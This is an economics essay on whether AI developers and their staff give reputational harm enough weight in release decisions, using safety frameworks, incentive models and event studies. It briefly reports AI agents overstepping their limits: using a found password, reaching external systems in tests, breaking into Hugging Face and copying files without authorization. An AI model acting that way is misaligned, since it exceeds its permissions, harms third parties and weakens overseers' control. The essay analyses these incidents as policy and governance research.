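# Do AI Developers and Their Staff Give Reputational Harm Enough Weight in Release Decisions?

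## What is decided at a release, and what does reputational harm mean?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When one of them finishes a model, it faces a release decision about whether to make the model available, when, and to whom. A launch brings revenue and attention within days. If it goes wrong, the damage, including damage to the company's reputation, takes longer to occur and may never occur. Economists have long asked whether people in other industries who gain early from a decision give enough weight to later losses. The same question applies to AI developers, their staff and their investors.

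Suppose a model is ready for release. It beats everything on the market, the sales department has promised it to large customers by the end of the month, and a rival is rumored to be launching within two weeks. But in a handful of trials the model went beyond its instructions and used a password it had come across, and some of the testers want six more weeks to learn how often this happens. The finance department can estimate fairly well what the delay would cost, but the testers can't tell the chief executive what it would prevent.

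### The options

The chief executive can release the model to everyone, delay it, restrict who may use it or withhold it. Possible restrictions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include identity checks, limits on how much a customer may use the model, policies that reserve the strongest capabilities for trusted users, and a gradual expansion to more users, with monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company attached stronger safeguards to the release of Astra, the first model it designated as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

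Developers can reverse some of these choices. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although doing so angers customers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, the developer cannot recall it.

A developer can also delay a model well before its launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a slowdown on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that Anthropic had moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January.

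Staff may still use a model that their company withholds from customers, which is why OpenAI's framework extends to significant agents "deployed only internally". A withheld model can also endanger the company's reputation, because an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorization, can happen in testing. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

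### Who decides

Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy for the gravest risks that sets out which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it must have before further training or release. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Once tests indicate that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have matching safeguards in place. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI and Amazon, for instance, set conditions only for halting a deployment.

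These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to the older one for the details of who decides.

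At OpenAI, staff test the model and describe its abilities in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions for the launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can act without the group. OpenAI included this last power so that the group could not "filibuster".

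The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair when OpenAI made it an independent body. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Product teams have no formal role in the procedure. Their case presumably reaches the chief executive, who is responsible for both revenue and safety, through ordinary management.

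Parts of this arrangement are unsettled. eWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists.

Under these rules, the rival in the example matters only in limited circumstances. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. An expected launch does not qualify. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

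Under version 2.2 (2025) of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board. Version 3 replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, and Anthropic now argues its case in periodic reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process before internal deployment and changes in how the reports are governed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the commentator thezvi's blog, relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, more now depends on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

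Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under version 3.0 (2025), a model that reaches one of these levels goes on general release only after the company's responsible governance body finds the written safety case adequate.

All of these policies concern very large harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A leak of customer data, or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, would normally fall far below both thresholds but could still badly damage a company's reputation. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser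 harms, but the formal rule against deployment does not cover those harms, so whether to risk them remains largely a matter of business judgment.

### What counts as reputational loss

Reputational loss is the value a company loses because customers, staff, investors or officials trust it less. It excludes fines, damages and the cost of repairs, even when the same event causes them.

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 show how reputational loss differs from legal and repair costs. During the summer its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Any money a court ordered OpenAI to pay would be a legal cost. The time engineers spend tightening the test environments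 is a repair cost. If a bank moves its business to a competitor because it no longer believes that OpenAI can contain its agents, that is reputational loss. One kind of harm can lead to another, since a lawsuit publicises the facts that make customers lose trust. Bonta also alleged a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and that allegation may alarm customers long before a court tests it.

The separation matters because the incentives work differently. A legislature can raise a fine by amending a statute, but it can't set how many customers leave. A fine also has a date and an amount, while a company can't easily measure what it loses when an engineer decides not to apply. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, likewise treat reputation and regulation as separate reasons for a developer to invest in safety. They expect a good reputation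 for safety to help a company attract talent and customers, and they cite surveys in which majorities worry about AI and support safety efforts. The surveys are suggestive at best, because people who worry about AI won't necessarily stop buying a company's products.

Each audience can withdraw something different. Consumers can quickly cancel a subscription, or keep it and stop confiding in the chatbot. Business customers move more slowly because they have signed contracts and built software around a particular model, but they can decline to renew, keep a second supplier in reserve or refuse to let the developer's agents act inside their systems. Recruits can take a job elsewhere, and staff can leave. Investors can refuse to invest or demand a larger share of the company for their money. Officials can withhold government contracts or trust a company less, which may mean more inspections and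 stricter conditions than a trusted competitor would face.

These groups have different concerns. An insurer that uses a model to process claims may care a great deal about leaked data and very little about whether the model could help a malicious biologist. Delaying a release also reduces trust, because customers dislike broken promises and investors may take a late launch as a sign that the company is falling behind. The chief executive should therefore compare the expected loss of trust under each option.

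### Two benchmarks

"Too little weight" can mean two things, and an invented example shows the difference. A company would earn $200 million more by launching now than by waiting two months. Launching now carries a 10 per cent chance of an incident that waiting would prevent. The incident would bring no fines or repair costs, but the loss of trust would cost the company $3 billion over the following years. The expected loss is $300 million, which is more than the gain, so the company should wait. Its executives, however, count only the customers who would leave in the first few months and put the loss at $1 billion. That makes the expected loss $100 million, which is less than the gain, so they launch.

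A company underweights reputational harm against its own interest when it decides as if the loss were smaller than it should expect over the long run. Patient shareholders would object to this, whatever they thought of the public good. The next section uses a formal model to explain how rational people can end up deciding this way.

Suppose the executives are right that the lost trust would come to $1 billion, and that the incident is a wave of fraud in which swindlers use the model to write convincing messages. The victims lose $6 billion. Few of them are customers, and few ever learn which model wrote the message that deceived them, so they have no trust to withdraw. Their expected loss is $600 million. The benefits of the release are the company's $200 million and, say, $100 million for users who get the model two months sooner. The company has weighed its reputation correctly and has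 still released a model that is expected to do more harm than good.

A company that decides based on its own expected loss when the harm to others is larger is underweighting, measured against society's interest. Its reputational loss is also a poor measure of the public's loss, because much of the business it loses goes to competitors. The company's loss can also be larger than the public's. An embarrassing but harmless failure might cost a developer $1 billion in trust and hurt almost nobody. A company that held back a useful model for fear of such a failure would be serving its own interest but would be too cautious by society's standard.

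The two faults need different remedies. Better-designed pay or a more watchful board could correct a company that misjudges its own interest. Neither would necessarily help the fraud victims, who need some rule or liability that makes the company weigh their losses in its decision.

### What would show underweighting

A release that ended badly is weak evidence that the developer misjudged the risk. A developer that judges its risks perfectly and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident at each of ten independent launches still has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. A careless developer can also go years without an incident.

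Better evidence would be what the decision-makers knew and expected at the time, such as a memo in which executives estimated the lost business and then left it out of the comparison, or a series of internal forecasts that were too low across many launches. Where no documents are available, timing may help. If a developer took larger risks shortly before its executives could sell shares, by releasing models no safer than ones it had held back at other times, early personal gain would be a plausible explanation. A rushed launch before a funding round is harder to interpret, because the company may need the money to survive, and rushing might then serve its long-run interest. For society's benchmark, the executives' forecasts matter less than estimates of the harm to outsiders and of how much of that harm the company bore.

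Cautious decisions are also hard to interpret. Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing costly choices it made, including delaying its Mythos model. According to thezvi, Amodei also remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A company may delay a model because of conscience, fear for its reputation or a shortage of computing power, and the announcement may read much the same in every case.

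Outsiders also see only part of what happens. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the AI Incident Database has more than 2,000 reports but covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, leaving out near misses. This is a serious gap here because a near miss shows how a developer treats a warning that has not yet harmed it. The paper proposes that developers report such events to governments, to one another and to independent experts. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal models, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for them, according to ITPro. The tasks ITPro describes cover the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them, but not how executives weigh a launch.

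## Why might a rational decision-maker give later reputational harm too little weight?

Suppose a company must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months. Let B be what the company gains by releasing now, p the probability of an incident that the extra testing would have prevented, and q the probability that outsiders discover such an incident and trace it to the company. L is the reputational loss the company then suffers, and H is the harm the incident does to everyone else.

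The company should wait if its expected reputational loss from an early release, pqL, is larger than B. Society does better with the delay if pH is larger than B. The second condition leaves out q because people suffer just as much from an incident that nobody traces, and it leaves out L because competitors pick up much of the lost business.

A chief executive who owns shares may face another comparison if they will have sold some of them by the time the loss arrives. Let k be the fraction of the stake they still hold then, and d the extra discount factor they apply to a future loss. The gain applies to the whole stake but the loss only to the remaining shares, so the chief executive compares B with kd·pqL. The size of the stake cancels out, so owners of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent would make the same decision if they cared only about their shares.

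### A worked example

In an invented example, releasing now gains the company $1 billion, the chance of a preventable incident is 5 per cent, and q is 0.8. The incident would cost the company $30 billion in lost trust and other people $60 billion. When the loss arrives, the chief executive will still hold 60 per cent of their current stake (k = 0.6), and they discount the loss by a further 10 per cent (d = 0.9).

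The company's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × $30 billion, or $1.2 billion. That is more than $1 billion, so the company should wait. The chief executive counts only 0.6 × 0.9 of that loss, about $0.65 billion, and so releases the model. Society's expected harm is $3 billion. The chief executive knows the true values of p, q and L and still decides against the company's interest.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

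| | Starting value | The company should release if | The chief executive would wait if |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, gain from releasing now | $1bn | above $1.2bn | below $0.65bn |
| p, chance of the incident | 5% | below 4.2% | above 7.7% |
| q, chance of discovery | 0.8 | below 0.67 | never (q = 1 gives $0.81bn) |
| L, reputational loss | $30bn | below $25bn | above $46.3bn |
| k, stake still held | 0.6 | no effect | above 0.93 |
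| d, discount | 0.9 | no effect | never (d = 1 gives $0.72bn) |

Requiring the chief executive to hold nearly all the shares until the loss arrives would reverse the decision, but neither perfect patience nor certain discovery would. The probability of discovery, q, still matters a great deal to the company. If q fell to 0.6, the expected loss would be $0.9 billion, and even a chief executive who served the shareholders faithfully would release a model that society should want held back.

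What users gain from getting the model early, beyond what they pay, also counts on society's side of the comparison. If that gain is less than $2 billion, society is still better off with the delay. If it is $2.5 billion, society is better off with the release, but the company should still wait in its own interest because it can't charge for users' gain. On the other hand, if $0.6 billion of the company's gain is business taken from rivals, society gains only the remaining $0.4 billion plus whatever users get.

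This crude model treats the incident as a single event that two months of testing would certainly prevent, and it leaves out fines and damages. L is the hardest number to estimate, and losses measured in other industries are only a rough guide to it.

### Selling before the loss arrives

For k to matter, something has to keep the risk out of the share price. If buyers of the chief executive's shares knew about the 5 per cent risk, they would pay less for them, and the chief executive would bear the expected loss on the day of the sale. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the same logic for good news, where even the shortest-term holders benefit from an investment because the share price rises before the investment pays off.

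*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a company whose managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for example by cutting service to clients. The terms get worse the more they borrow. The company's underlying earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the total, including anything borrowed, and use it to predict future earnings. The managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the resulting price and keep the rest.

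They go on borrowing until the last dollar added to this year's earnings costs the company

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

next year. Here r is the return that investors require, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly investors revise their forecasts when current earnings change. If managers sell nothing, the expression comes to 1 + r, the right amount for a patient owner. Suppose instead that r is 10 per cent, that managers sell 40 per cent of their shares, as the chief executive does in the example above, and that α is 0.2. They will then sacrifice $3.30 next year for the last dollar this year, where a patient owner would stop at $1.10.

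Investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they subtract the amount they expect. If one manager stopped, investors would still mark down that company's earnings, so every manager keeps inflating them. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if nobody inflated earnings.

An early release resembles this borrowing because it brings in revenue now but reduces trust later. The simple model may also understate the problem. Investors treat strong launch sales as a sign of strong sales to come, so the launch raises the company's share price by more than the sales are worth. Someone about to sell shares therefore weighs a company gain of more than $1 billion against the loss.

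Outsiders can see when an AI developer releases a model, but they can't easily tell how much testing the company skipped, and the mechanism depends on such cuts being hidden. Stein expects managers to spare investments that show up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. By the same reasoning, publishing test results should weaken the temptation to skip testing if readers can judge whether the tests were adequate.

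The assumption about earnings fits AI developers less well. Stein argues that current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose future depends on a product it hasn't yet developed, so α is low and the pressure is weaker. Even with α at zero, the example still gives a sacrifice of $1.83 for the last dollar, because the price doesn't reflect the hidden borrowing. Investors may also watch something other than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that can pursue either growth or profit margins, and investors who shift their attention between the two. A developer valued for its growth would have more reason to inflate its user numbers than its profits. Many developers are also private, so their share price moves at funding rounds and organised sales, and large private investors can ask questions that ordinary shareholders can't.

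The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein argues against, held that stock market pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money on projects they like. Some of what managers call long-term investment probably is waste, and a delay for more testing could be too. Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which seems to show that investors reward patience. Stein replies that managers who set too high a bar announce only exceptionally good projects, so we should expect prices to rise even if managers invest too little. For the same reason, a rise in a developer's share price after it postponed a launch wouldn't show that developers postpone often enough.

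### Careers

A person can also leave before the loss arrives. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, republished in a journal in 1999) models career concerns, or how the prospect of being judged by future employers affects people's present choices. In the basic model, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. At the start, nobody knows the manager's talent, including the manager. Employers watch results, revise their estimate of the talent and set the next wage accordingly.

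The manager therefore works harder than the current wage alone would justify to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, but the manager can't stop without looking worse than average. Stein built his model on the same idea. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when each result changes employers' opinion a lot, and weakens as the manager's record grows. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, found mathematical errors in the 1999 version but concluded that the results remain qualitatively the same.

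A manager's extra effort is good for the company, but other ways of improving today's results may not be, because the manager cares about future wages and the company cares about money, and an action's effect on one may have little to do with its effect on the other. A product leader at an AI developer can put a successful launch on a résumé within weeks. If an incident follows a year later, this person may be working somewhere else, and even someone who reads the full investigation may not know whose idea it was to skip the last round of tests. The chance that outsiders trace the incident to an individual is then much lower than q, the chance that they trace it to the company. Low personal blame, like a low k, shrinks the part of the loss that counts in the decision.

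Holmström's model describes one person whose results employers can see, while hundreds of people contribute to a release. It leaves out harm that appears years later, and it assumes that all employers want the same thing. AI employers don't all want the same thing, and a researcher who hopes to move to a safety institute might gain more from arguing for a delay than from meeting the deadline.

### Undetected harm and limits on what a company can lose

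In the worked example, the company's expected loss is $1.2 billion, while society's is $3 billion. Part of the gap comes from q, and the rest comes from the difference between L and H. The law could narrow that difference by making the company pay for the harm it does.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the threat of liability is limited by what the injurer owns. A person who owns $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. The socially best amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident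 it causes, an injurer with very few assets takes no care. Once assets pass a certain threshold, care rises with them.

Reputational loss has the same limit, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. Once an accident is bad enough to ruin the company, it has no reputation left to protect, and a worse accident adds nothing to its loss. Suppose the company in the example had to pay for all $60 billion of harm and also lost $30 billion in trust, but was worth only $40 billion, reputation included. Its expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 billion, or $1.6 billion, compared with $3.6 billion for a company that could pay in full. Liability would still give the company a stronger reason to wait, but it wouldn't change the chief executive's mind, because kd times $1.6 billion is only about $0.86 billion.

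A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because taking the required care removes its liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. Shavell finds that under negligence, injurers start taking the right amount of care at a level of assets below the whole loss. For this to work in AI, a court would have to decide how much testing of a new model is enough.

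Compulsory insurance could make a company pay in advance, through its premiums, for harm it couldn't afford later. This works if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful, because its own assets are no longer at risk. An insurer could more easily verify that a developer had restricted access to a model than judge whether the testers had checked for the right problems.

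Shavell's model assumes that a company's assets are small compared with the damage it might do. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for most accidents, so the limit on what a company can lose matters mainly for the catastrophes that OpenAI's framework covers and for a young company close to bankruptcy. The model also treats care as effort that costs no money, whereas six more weeks of testing costs a developer revenue. Shavell thought this complication unimportant, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) re-examines the comparison of liability rules in light of the assumption.

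Economists long used the same terms for injurers who can't pay and injurers who aren't caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the two should be kept separate. They are separate in the model, where better detection raises q but doesn't increase the amount a company can pay. In the worked example, certain detection would raise the company's expected loss to $1.5 billion, which is half of society's expected loss.

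An AI incident can easily go undetected. For example, a company may be the only one that knows its agent copied a file it shouldn't have. A company concerned about its reputation therefore has an incentive to work on preventing visible failures first. Delaney and colleagues note that training a chatbot on human feedback makes offensive replies less likely, and so reduces the chance of embarrassing incidents. They expect less reputational benefit for now from methods for supervising more advanced systems, because these methods are too early in their development to help with current products.

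The company also has some control over q. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers prepare to restrict or shut down a released model that turns out to be dangerous. They list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a developer might hesitate to do so. Fear for its reputation gives a company a reason to delay a launch, but after the launch the same fear may discourage it from withdrawing the model, because a withdrawal would make it public that something went wrong.

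### Shared reputations

L also depends on whether people blame the company or the whole industry. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, journal article 1996) models a buyer who knows only part of a seller's record and so judges the seller partly by what its group has done in the past. The group's reputation would be irrelevant if individual records were fully visible, and no member would have a reason to behave well if those records were completely hidden.

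His model has honest sellers, who never cheat, dishonest sellers, who always cheat, and opportunists, who cheat when they gain by it. Buyers can offer a seller valuable work that requires trust or less valuable work that is safer if the seller cheats. In the simplest version, an opportunist stays honest if the gain from cheating is smaller than the discounted chance of exposure times the extra value of being trusted. This is nearly the same as comparing B with pqL.

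A clean record is worth protecting when most other sellers are honest, because buyers then trust anyone with no known offence. If most sellers cheat, buyers distrust even those with clean records, so opportunists gain nothing from staying honest and cheat too. Either situation can sustain itself in the same market. In an extension of the model, a single period in which cheating is unusually profitable can move a market permanently from trust to distrust. Sellers who cheated during that period have damaged records, so they keep cheating. Newcomers face the suspicion those sellers created, and if it lasts long enough, they also find honesty unprofitable. A one-period crackdown on cheating has no lasting effect.

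Suppose the $30 billion in the example is the value of the trust that the whole industry loses, and a third of that loss falls on rivals. The company's own loss is then $20 billion and its expected loss is $0.8 billion, so releasing now is in its interest, although waiting would be better for the industry. L also shrinks if the public already distrusts AI companies in general, since there is less trust to lose.

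Tirole assumes a large population of sellers who come and go, and buyers who can't tell new sellers from established ones. Frontier developers fit these assumptions poorly. There are few of them, business customers know whose model they pay for, and journalists keep long records. Customers who leave one developer often go to another, which makes the company's loss larger than the industry's. His result that distrust becomes permanent also depends on bad records never fading, and he suggests studying what happens when people forget. The model is more convincing for voters and legislators, who may respond to one company's incident by distrusting or regulating all developers.

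Tirole also applies the theory to workers within a company. A car buyer doesn't know which worker fitted the brakes, so the buyer relies on the brand's reputation, and the worker has a reason to be careful only if the employer detects poor work and dismisses people for it. If the job pays well because the company has a good name, dismissal is a serious threat. If the name is already damaged, the job is worth less, so the worker has less reason to protect it. An AI engineer with other job offers has less to fear from dismissal than a worker in Tirole's model.

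### Rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The prize is so large that each team has a reason to finish first, even if it must skimp on safety. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another.

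Suppose that, in the worked example, a company that waits would permanently lose $1 billion of business if a rival launched during the two months, and would lose none of it by launching now. If the rival is certain to wait, B stays at $1 billion and the company should wait too. B rises by $0.1 billion for every 10 percentage points added to the chance of a rival launch. Once that chance exceeds 20 per cent, B is greater than the expected reputational loss of $1.2 billion and the company should launch now. Two companies with the same numbers could both wait because each expects the other to, or both launch because each fears the other will, though both would prefer the first outcome.

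OpenAI's rule against weakening safeguards merely because it expects a rival to launch keeps this kind of fear from affecting its safeguards, if the company follows the rule. O'Brien and colleagues see a similar problem after release, when a careful company that withdraws a model may fall behind one that doesn't. The $1 billion only changes hands, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. The rival still affects whether a delay is worthwhile for society, because a delay prevents less harm if criminals can use the rival's model in the meantime.

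In the race model, developers compete once, for a prize that justifies almost any risk. Actual developers release one AI system after another to customers who can remember the last failure, so reputation has time to matter. The race model fits better if a company's leaders believe that a single system will decide the outcome. In that case B is enormous, and no plausible reputational loss would outweigh it.

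In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams need some safety just to make a system that works in the real world. This is true of reliability, because a coding agent that deletes customers' files won't sell for long. Part of the testing therefore pays for itself. The objection is much weaker for misuse, because a system can work well for customers while also helping criminals.

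### When the result is too much caution

The same reasoning can produce excessive caution. Suppose the chance of an incident is only 1 per cent, with everything else as in the worked example. The company's expected loss is $0.24 billion and society's is $0.6 billion, so releasing the model now is better for both. A safety reviewer who owns 0.001 per cent of the company would gain $10,000 from the early release and expect to lose about $1,300 on the shares. But the reviewer would also take the blame for a discovered incident and lose $2 million in future pay. The chance of that is 0.8 per cent, so the expected career loss is $16,000, and the reviewer prefers to delay.

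The reviewer is too cautious because they get no credit for a safe launch. An $8,000 bonus for a safe launch would be enough to reverse their preference. A product leader at the same company may have the opposite problem, getting plenty of credit for the launch and little blame for what follows. The company's decision then depends on which of them has the final say.

Shavell notes that a risk-averse injurer who can afford to pay for all the harm from an accident would also presumably take more care than is socially best. A founder whose entire fortune is in one company might behave this way, even though investors with shares in many companies would prefer to take the risk.

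L is larger for a company whose customers choose it because they trust it. If a developer's main customers are banks and hospitals that chose it for its safety record, an incident could drive away most of them. With L at $50 billion in the worked example, the chief executive's discounted loss is $1.08 billion, which is enough to delay the release even though the chief executive sells shares early and discounts the future.

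A large enough L can make a company more cautious than society would want. Suppose L is $80 billion, p is 2 per cent, and users would gain $0.5 billion from having the model early. The company's expected loss of $1.28 billion exceeds what it would gain from an early release, so it should wait in its own interest. For society, the expected harm is $1.2 billion and the gains are $1.5 billion, so release is better. The chief executive counts only 54 per cent of the company's loss, so releasing the model serves the chief executive's interest as well as society's. If the board made the chief executive hold 90 per cent of the shares until the loss arrived, the chief executive would delay the release, which would be best for the company but worse for society.

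## How much reputation do companies in other industries lose after accidents and misconduct?

The examples in the previous section used invented figures for L, the value of lost trust, and changing the figure often reversed the decision. Since the 1980s, economists have estimated such losses, mostly from share prices, for companies involved in fraud, pollution, crashes and recalls.

### How an event study works

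A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If bad news makes them expect fewer customers or more expensive loans, the price falls at once, although the lost business may take years to appear in the accounts. An event study estimates how much the news moved the price by comparing the shares' actual return with the return they would probably have had without the news.

The researcher begins by finding the day on which investors learned the news. Data from roughly the year before show how the company's shares usually move with the market. A regression on those data gives two numbers: β, the percentage by which the shares tend to move when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α, their average daily drift. The abnormal return on any day is then

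AR = R − α − βRₘ

where R is the return on the company's shares and Rₘ is the market's. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news, to catch leaks and slow reactions.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with α at zero and β at 1.2.

| | Market | Predicted for the company | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.6% | 0 |
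| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.2% | −4.0% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.4% | −1.0% |

The abnormal returns add up to −5 per cent, so the news cost shareholders about $5 billion. If the company pays a fine of $0.5 billion, compensation of $1 billion and repair costs of $0.5 billion, the remaining $3 billion is the estimated reputational loss.

Any error in the other figures carries over into that remainder. If investors had expected a fine of $2 billion, the true reputational loss would have been only $1.5 billion. Investors may also have suspected the problem already. If they had thought it 40 per cent likely, the share price would already have included 40 per cent of the loss, and the $5 billion fall would be the remaining 60 per cent of a total loss of about $8.3 billion.

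Share prices also move for no visible reason. If a company's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its three-day total has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a 5 per cent fall over three days could easily be chance. For the average across 40 unrelated companies, the standard deviation is about 0.55 points, which is why researchers study many similar events together. An event study of one incident at one AI company can detect only a very large loss.

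### Accounting fraud

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives some of the largest estimates. It examines all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The news in these cases came out in stages, over more than four years on average. A company might admit an irregularity, then announce an investigation, then face charges and a shareholder lawsuit. The paper adds up the abnormal returns on the announcement days. Shares fell by an average of 25 per cent on the day of the first revelation, and the 384 companies with full data lost an average of 38 per cent over all the announcements.

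False accounts had inflated these companies' share prices, so the prices would have fallen when the truth came out even if nobody trusted the companies any less. To estimate this correction, the researchers multiplied each company's largest asset write-off by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry. For example, if a company's largest write-off was $10 million and its industry's ratio was 1.5, they estimated that it had been overvalued by $15 million.

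Together the 384 companies lost $152.5 billion. The correction of their inflated values accounted for 24.5 per cent of this, and fines and lawsuit settlements for 8.8 per cent. The remaining two-thirds, about $101.5 billion, is the estimated loss of reputation, which is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

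This remainder includes repair costs as well as lost trust, because Karpoff and colleagues count the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. About a third of the companies also filed for bankruptcy, so investors may have been reacting to businesses that were failing anyway. But among the 194 companies that survived, reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, at 73 per cent. The figures may leave out large legal bills, but even if each company had spent as much on its defence as it paid in fines and settlements, reputation would still account for more than half of the total.

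Reputation tended to make up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had many intangible assets, although the statistical evidence is modest. The proposed explanation is that these companies depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract. AI developers are in a similar position, since no contract can specify how a model should behave in every situation.

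The researchers warn that managers who underestimate these losses will spend too little on protecting their company's reputation, but they did not test whether managers do underestimate them. Their data also cover only companies that the authorities caught, so a manager who expected to escape detection might have understood the potential losses and taken the chance.

### Fines on British companies

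When news of misconduct comes out over several years, a researcher can easily miss a leak or include a share price fall that had another cause. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011, when the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholder lawsuits hardly existed there, so investors didn't have to guess what a later court case might cost.

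The researchers started with 341 cases and kept 40. They dropped cases that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, had an unknown amount of compensation, or coincided with a change of ownership or other company news. Over three days, the 40 companies lost an average of 1.68 per cent of their value. Fines came to 0.15 per cent and compensation to 0.12 per cent, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. That is about nine times the fines, which is the paper's headline finding, and about five times the fines and compensation combined.

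The average covers two groups of cases with very different results. In 26 cases the company harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgages or delaying important news to shareholders. In the other 14 it harmed outsiders, as when a bank failed to carry out proper checks against money laundering.

| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
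| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none detected |

Fines were slightly higher in the cases that harmed outsiders, so regulators did not regard those cases as trivial. Companies probably lose more reputation for harming customers because a customer who hears that a bank has cheated other customers has reason to expect the same treatment, whereas news that the bank missed a money launderer gives no such reason.

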